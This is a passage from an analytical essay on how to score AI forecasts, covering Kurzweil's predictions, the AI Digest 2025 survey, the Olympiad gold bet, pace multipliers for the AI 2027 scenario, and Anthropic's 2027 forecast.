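Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has a much longer record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and of 2019. Kurzweil, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009. He considered 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. Volunteers who graded the same book for a project called *Assessing Kurzweil* were far less generous:

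| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| 2009 | First group of volunteers | 42% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 30% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 24% |

Self-interest may explain part of the gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including a training centre that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. But forecasters with less at stake also grade their own forecasts generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a professional futurist describes a similar review of his own group's forecasts, which rated 88% of them correct or essentially correct, close to Kurzweil's figure.

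Some of the disagreement between graders comes from predictions with several parts. Suppose a prediction makes three independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right. A grader who requires all three to be right will mark such predictions correct 51% of the time, while one who requires only two will mark them correct 90% of the time. Splitting each prediction into single claims before grading removes most of this difference.

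Graders also have to guess what an unclear prediction meant. A commenter on the volunteers' results suggested that misreadings lower Kurzweil's score, because a randomly altered prediction will usually be false. But charitable graders can usually find a reading of a vague prediction that came true. Kurzweil, who knew what he had intended, could resolve every doubt in his own favour.

The guidance for volunteers in the 2009 grading, also published as *Assessing Kurzweil*, told them not to penalise trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gave the example of a predicted major pandemic in 2018, which graders should mark false or weakly false because of the date, whereas a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. These rules are reasonable for measuring how many statements were accurate, but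 they don't measure foresight, because a cautious or vague writer will do well under them.

Nobody recorded the consensus on each of these predictions in 1999, so we can't tell how many were minority calls. In a later paper on AI predictions, Armstrong called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. Both judgements are compatible with the table. A 42% success rate could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether the claims, made ten years ahead, were bold or obvious.

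The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that he did worse over 20 years than over ten, although different people did the grading. According to Slashdot, the volunteers marked 52% of the predictions for 2019 as plainly false. Many of these concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller might seem to be in the room. Several failures therefore came from one mistaken belief about virtual reality, and a scorer should group them, as with Kokotajlo's related successes.

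### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress, ran a much more precise exercise. Starting in late 2024, it asked volunteers to predict benchmark scores, company revenue, risk levels and public opinion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the answers with the organisers.

The 421 forecasters weren't typical of the public, or even of experts. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median was therefore the consensus of a group with unusually early timelines.

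| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
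| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On every measure except public concern, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change. The median was too low for Cybench and OSWorld, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, which made the question much easier for anyone who waited a week to answer. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure.

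The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. They expected about half of what the companies achieved, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

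The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

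An alarmist who gave 90% on all three questions would have scored 0.01. Because every settled question in this group had the same answer, the scores don't show whether a forecaster had insight or habitually expected the worst. A fourth question, about persuasion, might have helped, but OpenAI removed that category and the organisers left the question unsettled.

Some people also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 77% of the 906 ranges did, which is close to the 80% expected from good calibration, but the share varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The ranges covered only seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than 906 independent forecasts would. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, for example, dozens more ranges would have contained the answer.

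### Did people with early timelines forecast better?

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

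The people with earlier timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but some people with late timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks. They think high scores on tidy tests are weak evidence that a machine could replace a worker. Benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement, even if both sides predict them accurately.

The result also comes from only one year. Scores on all five benchmarks tend to rise when AI models improve, so they amount to one or two independent tests rather than five. The group that gave higher forecasts would probably have been more accurate than the other group in a year of much faster progress and less accurate in a slow year. The survey therefore gives no reason to trust either group more, but it is too small to show that they are equally good.

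Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. Her review on Planned Obsolescence shows that even a leading forecaster can be wrong in both directions. For 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. She felt she had made the opposite errors in previous years, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI would be.

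She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. The easier tasks included organising a child's birthday party, and the harder ones included organising a wedding for 100 guests. If these probabilities are right, her expected Brier score is 0.16. With only ten tasks, her actual score will be a rough guide to her calibration at best.

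Cotra reviewed all ten in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), as things stood on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models. One task was to play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, after about 112,000 steps. It is easy to verify that a model finished the game, but comparing it with a ten-year-old requires judging how quickly and how well a typical child would play.

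AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the survey's second round. The new round again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds questions about how much AI speeds up people's work. Its results can't be complete until the year is over.

### The Olympiad gold medal

The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky over the Mathematical Olympiad is easier to score, because both men gave a probability and the event happened. Several other forecasts from around the same time are available for comparison:

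| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, after one trader's large bet | 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |
| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |

Every forecaster in the table gave a gold medal less than a 50% chance. Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano because he gave it a higher probability, and the superforecasters scored much worse than either.

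The Olympiad question is famous because an AI won gold, so this comparison selects a question by its outcome, which Lerch and colleagues warned against. The 2022 tournament also included questions about many unlikely events that didn't happen, and low forecasts on those questions earned good scores. The gold medal is fair evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but not that they were worse forecasters in general.

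The wording of the question also mattered. The models that reached the gold standard in 2025 all failed problem 6, usually the hardest, so a question about a perfect score would have resolved to no and reversed the order in the table. One of Cotra's 80% forecasts for 2026 is that an AI will solve that year's hardest problem.

### What the expert panels expected

More recent panels have also underestimated AI in some cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the consensus (the median answer from a panel of experts) was that the best AI would score 14% on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. New results arrived soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

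Whether superforecasters or experts are more sceptical about AI progress depends on the survey, so a scorer can't use "superforecasters" as shorthand for the sceptical side. In 2022 the superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a much lower probability than the experts did. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

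The same survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The experts said 3.4 hours, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the research group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, so later respondents had more information, as with o3 in the AI Digest survey.

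### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics deserve the same credit as anyone else for a dated claim that turns out right. The superforecasters' sceptical forecast of 2.3% did badly, but in the AI Digest survey, the respondents with later timelines, who were sceptics by that group's standards, did slightly better than the others. Forecasters who expected the public to stay mostly uninterested in AI during 2025 also beat the median.

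Kokotajlo's essay also contains sceptical claims. He wrongly predicted that enthusiasm for chatbots would fade in 2024. He also predicted that AI wouldn't have sped up world economic growth by 2026, and gave this as an example when he told Collier that, if anything, he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. He wrote that self-driving cars didn't seem to be coming "anytime soon", but this claim shouldn't count as a hit or a miss because it has no deadline.

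The best-known critics are often harder to score because their most quoted remarks are verdicts on other people's forecasts. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, says that Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. The remark leaves open which of its events won't happen, and by when. His description of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy" has the same problem. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. This is a substantial claim about the technology, but it needs a deadline and a test before it can be scored as a hit or a miss.

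Critics could make such remarks scoreable by adding how fast they expect progress to be relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A critic who had predicted slower progress than in the scenario would have been right so far, but one who had predicted less than half its pace would have been wrong.

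| Claim | Scoreable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The hype is building" (Kokotajlo, for 2022) | No | It gives no measure of hype |
| Widespread AI propaganda (Kokotajlo, for 2024) | Hardly | Nobody agreed how to measure its effect |
| *AI 2027* is a work of fiction (Marcus) | No | It names no event or date |
| Language models won't lead to human-level intelligence (LeCun) | Not yet | It has no deadline or agreed test |
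| A 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | Yes | It has a probability, a date and an outcome |

Forecasters who expect AGI early also get credit for claims that aren't settled. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which expected AGI by 2027. It marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. "On track" is a reasonable description of progress, but it doesn't count as a hit. The only settled prediction, that openly available models would fall behind, was wrong.

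Even when sceptics make checkable claims, their hit rate can overstate their skill. Luu's *futurist predictions* reviewed several public forecasters and gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%. Caplan had mostly made very conservative predictions and taken the other side of other people's bad bets. That is a sensible way to win money, but many informed people would have taken the same side. A better measure would be how much more accurate he was than the consensus, and that difference might be small.

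Collier ended her interview by agreeing with a remark she had seen online, that wildly optimistic forecasters have been right about AI more often than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agreed, though he said that a few people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Any count of who was right should include those failed forecasts, as well as the moderate forecasts that came true but went unnoticed because uneventful years get little attention.

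## Scoring a date for transformative AI before it arrives

Transformative AI can arrive only once, so a forecast of its date will never have the 20 or 100 outcomes that a scorer would like. It also hasn't arrived yet, and forecasters define it differently. These are some of the milestones they use:

| Milestone | Used by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
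| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

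A scorer should compare dates only for the same milestone, because someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may agree entirely with someone who expects AGI in 2032.

Some of the dates are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, those forecasts are void, like any other claim whose condition fails. The forecasters should say beforehand how large a slowdown would count, because otherwise they could use any short pause to excuse a missed date.

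### The probability already spent

A scorer can grade a forecaster's distribution over dates every year, using the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened yet. Suppose an early forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a late forecaster gave it 2%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the late forecaster by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. This is weak evidence because the early forecaster also thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive by then.

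The test is much harsher for anyone who was confident about a near date. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Elon Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026. If he meant a 90% chance and AGI has not arrived by then, the evidence would favour the late forecaster over him by about ten to one.

### How to calculate a pace multiplier

A scorer who wants more evidence than this has to look at what each forecaster expected to happen before transformative AI arrives. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible because it attaches numbers to a detailed story about the next few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo later compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened. Their method is to check whether events are roughly following the story, then speed up or slow down the rest of it to match.

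The pace multiplier is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For a quantity that should rise steadily, the simplest version is:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{actual change}}{\text{predicted change}}$$

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was 19% of the predicted pace.

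A scorer can also compare how long something took with how long the forecast said it would take. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so it moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland put the figure at 44%.

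Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the team's published graph, which contained an error. I am inclined to score the graph's forecast, because readers saw that one, and to report the other figure beside it.

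In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their preferred aggregates ranged from 58% to 66%, but the plain average across the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

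Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged within each category first, so that computing power didn't count seven times. They argued that most of the uncertainty about AI timelines concerns what a given amount of computing power will achieve, which I think is a good reason. But the choice of averaging method greatly affects the projected date. The scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin in late 2027, and at 84%, in spring 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028.

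### When the starting point was wrong

The lowest figure in the grading was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts put it at only 17% of the scenario's prediction and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping in early 2025.

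For example, suppose a forecaster thinks AI currently makes research 1.2 times as fast and expects this to reach 1.4 in a year. A year later the figure is 1.23, but better evidence shows that it started at 1.05. Progress was 15% of the predicted pace (0.03/0.20) if measured from the original starting point, but 90% (0.18/0.20) if measured from the corrected one.

Both figures are useful because they show that the forecaster was nearly right about the rate of change but wrong about the level. The error in the level means that AI will reach any given speed-up later than forecast.

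### The gradings since February

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may have come from a change in what it graded. It dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slower than predicted, and those about late-2025 computing power. Dropping them makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a record of the forecasters' accuracy should keep the old misses.

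The August grading also covered claims without numbers. In the scenario, the Chinese government combined the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this didn't appear to have happened. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to an independent estimate of seven months. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The survey chosen to measure this showed no progress, though the forecasters thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure.

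In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR used an internal index combining many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

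Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the same figure and calculated that it put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario was then 19 months old, so events were moving at about 126% of its pace on this one measure. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the multiplier would be 1.45 instead of 1.7.

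Other evidence from the same month points in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work and found that the tasks it could complete there were much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

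It is too early to replace the August estimate with METR's 126%, because that figure comes from one company and the public version of METR's report leaves out some of the evidence about what caused the acceleration. But a scorer who ignored the figure would miss the most direct evidence yet on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Why an outside check found a delay of only one month

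*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading, concluded in October that events were about one month behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had predicted a score of 65% for August on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.5 scored 82%, close to the scenario's 85%.

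This is closer to a pace of 65% than it sounds. The scenario was published only four months before its August deadline, so something that took five months happened at 80% of the predicted pace. If the same proportional delay continued, the events predicted for January 2027 would arrive around June 2027.

The choice of scores explains some of the remaining gap. The 82% came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel. A commenter questioned whether that should count and calculated that, even if it did, the score had risen by two points a month, or 67% of the predicted three. The OSWorld results also came from a revised version of the test. One model had scored eight points higher on the revised version than on the original, while another had scored seven points lower.

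### The scenario's date and the authors' medians

A scorer grading both the scenario and its authors has to separate three dates: the scenario's date, the year each author thought most likely, and each author's median.

According to AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026), the overall timeline in *AI 2027* was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, which was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

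A story built from the most likely event at every step will usually run too fast. Suppose a project has four steps, each with a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking nine. The most likely length of each step is three months, which adds up to a year. But the chance that all four go quickly is 24%, and the project's median length is 18 months. Lifland and his co-authors didn't follow this procedure exactly, since they also adjusted their story to seem plausible overall, but the same problem probably made the story somewhat too fast.

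If 2027 ends without AGI, the scenario's date will be wrong, but that won't refute Lifland's median of 2031. His score will depend on how much probability he gave to the years that have passed. If AGI arrives in 2027, he shouldn't get full credit for the scenario's date, because he helped write the scenario but his own median was four years later.

### Getting from indicators to a date

A forecaster can be right about all the indicators and still be wrong about the date. The indicators also overlap. If the 15 predictions in the February grading had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent predictions.

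The second difficulty is that forecasters who give very different dates for transformative AI often expect the same things to happen before it arrives. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Lifland and the company Mechanize, whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. One critic of *AI 2027* likewise expected events to depart significantly from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when AI largely takes over its own development in the scenario.

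Suppose someone who expects early AGI gave an 80% chance that events would roughly follow the scenario through 2026, and a sceptic gave 60%. If events follow it, the evidence favours the first person by only 1.33 to 1. A listener who began with 20% confidence in the early view should raise it to 25%.

Second Thoughts originally said that the two sides' predictions "do not diverge" until AI is far more capable. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and the blog softened the claim. I think Lifland is right in principle, but the benchmark results of 2025 mostly did not distinguish between the two sides' predictions.

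A forecaster's score also depends on which tasks the indicators measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that if AI can complete ten-hour software tasks half the time on METR's tests, it can apparently do the same for tasks of around 200 hours when the results are cheap and easy to check. On randomly chosen software work inside AI companies, it can do so only for tasks of about three to five hours. Ryan Greenblatt, who made these estimates, had expected the easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, not 20 times. A forecaster scored against the same AI on the same day could therefore look far too cautious on one set of tasks and far too optimistic on another.

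Revenue avoids some of these problems because customers pay for actual use. By spring 2026 it had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, but Second Thoughts found it lower than the benchmark scores seemed to imply, possibly because businesses have trouble fitting AI into their work. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers, so it can rise without AI getting closer to replacing researchers.

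### How much the date depends on one uncertain number

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to predict the Automated Coder from coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple model assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is $u$ today, has to reach $U$, and the extra speed doubles every $D$ months, the wait is:

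$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The table keeps his other two estimates and changes the present uplift:

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
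| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the date moves by two and a half years depending on the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today. The METR study probably underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff may well have overestimated it.

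The team also made predictions from METR's task lengths and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for greater confidence. But the methods shared a model of how computing power and research would grow, and the same people chose the inputs. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but that unconscious bias was possible.

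Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. If METR is right, the model clearly underestimated progress. The three similar dates were therefore weaker confirmation than they seemed in August.

### Does accuracy over one year carry over to ten?

Little evidence exists on whether people who forecast the next year well also forecast distant events well. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old long-range forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it hard to learn much from them. Most were too vague to judge or lacked probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging how difficult the forecasts had been.

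The study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts up to 25 years ahead is among the best available. Specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear proliferation, but on changes to national borders they had no advantage even in the short run, and accuracy declined faster with time. This suggests that forecasters with a short-run advantage in a subject keep some of it over longer periods. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and rarely, whereas AI is changing quickly and has never reached the milestone in question.

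Skill can also fail to transfer between types of question. Alexander describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which, about a year ago, AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. Human forecasters may not have the same weakness, but the result is a reason to be careful with dates that assume no slowdown, since those forecasts are conditional too.

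A good one-year record is therefore a reason to take someone's AGI date more seriously, but not to adopt it. Shrinkage, described in the section on luck, should be stronger when the record covers a different kind of question from the forecast.

### Judging the revisions

Forecasters publish revised dates much more often than milestones arrive, so the revisions are themselves evidence. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

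| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved slightly in August 2026, then much further in November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as moving his median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

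Changing one's mind this often isn't a fault if the evidence justifies it. A well-reasoned forecast should change when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If a forecaster expects to say 60% next month, there is already a reason to say 60% today. For the probability $p$ of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030:

$$p_{\text{today}} = \text{expected value of } p_{\text{later}}$$

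The rule doesn't apply in the same way to a median date, which can move back every year because the event hasn't happened yet. But the passage of time can't explain most of the changes in the table. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026.

Up to April 2025 the changes mostly went one way. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five moves in the same direction suggest, but don't prove, that he was reacting too slowly. He attributed the first two mainly to faster progress than he had expected, though he wasn't sure about the second. The third came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines, and the last two partly from the team's own model. The rule also allows several small moves one way if there was a chance of a large move the other way.

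Metaculus's forecasts have also moved slightly earlier. The community median was 2033 in February 2026, according to the scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, and Metaculus's own question list showed October 2032 in late July. The two figures may not be for exactly the same question, so a change this small isn't worth much attention.

There is also a test for changing one's mind too much. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected total of the squared changes in a probability equals the expected fall in $p(1-p)$, the uncertainty term from the Brier score:

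$$E\left[\sum_t (p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then says 40%, 20%, 40% and 20% in the next four updates. The squared changes add up to 0.16, but the forecaster ends up as uncertain as they began. One such sequence could be bad luck. A forecaster who does this on many questions is probably overreacting to each piece of news.

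This test needs probabilities for the same deadline in every update, so a list of medians isn't enough. Forecasters could make it possible if each update gave the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a few fixed dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

The reasons for a revision matter too. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2028 because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and it hadn't happened. A reader can check this reasoning, whereas an unexplained change from 2028 to 2030 shows only that the forecaster changed their mind.

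A revision can also come too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that METR's report shouldn't have surprised so many people, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He has a point, but it was reasonable to trust an independent investigation more than a company's account of itself. Zvi still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

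### Making Anthropic's forecast checkable

In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Few companies have given an official date, and Greenblatt set out to make this one checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

From Anthropic's description of powerful AI, he inferred that it could almost fully automate AI research, other scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He set a generous deadline of the start of July 2027. If AI obviously can't do any of these things by then, the forecast has failed.

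The probability was harder to determine. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic's submission to the government said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and gave his own estimate as 6%. On those figures, Anthropic would lead by 2.12 in log score if powerful AI arrives in time, and Greenblatt would lead by 0.63 if it doesn't. If Anthropic meant only 25%, the leads would be 1.43 and 0.23.

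Greenblatt also wanted evidence before the deadline. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, mainly by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027*, to find what should happen on the way:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
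| December 2026 | Not needed | Nearly all research engineering, without human help |
| February 2027 | Not needed | Nearly all AI research |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. He also wrote down in advance how he would react to the results. For example, if the June milestones were met, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. Few forecasters commit themselves so clearly, and doing so makes the later revision much easier to judge.

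Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, so missing one wouldn't prove its forecast wrong. It had made one earlier prediction itself, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. As Greenblatt understood it, this hadn't come true, though he found the situation complicated and considered lines of code a poor measure of useful work.

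Anthropic's forecast is still open because its deadline is in July 2027. The staff survey's figure of 4 would meet the June milestone, while Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 would miss it. Both figures concern coding, which is only part of an engineer's job. Greenblatt defined the speed-up carefully but didn't specify who would measure it.

METR's report makes the forecast look more plausible than it did in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues now attribute roughly that much acceleration to AI. It seems unlikely that engineers are working ten times faster, so AI may be helping with other parts of research, or METR's estimate may be too high. Naam's data on real work are a reason to doubt that the September milestone was met.

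### Holding late forecasts to the same rules

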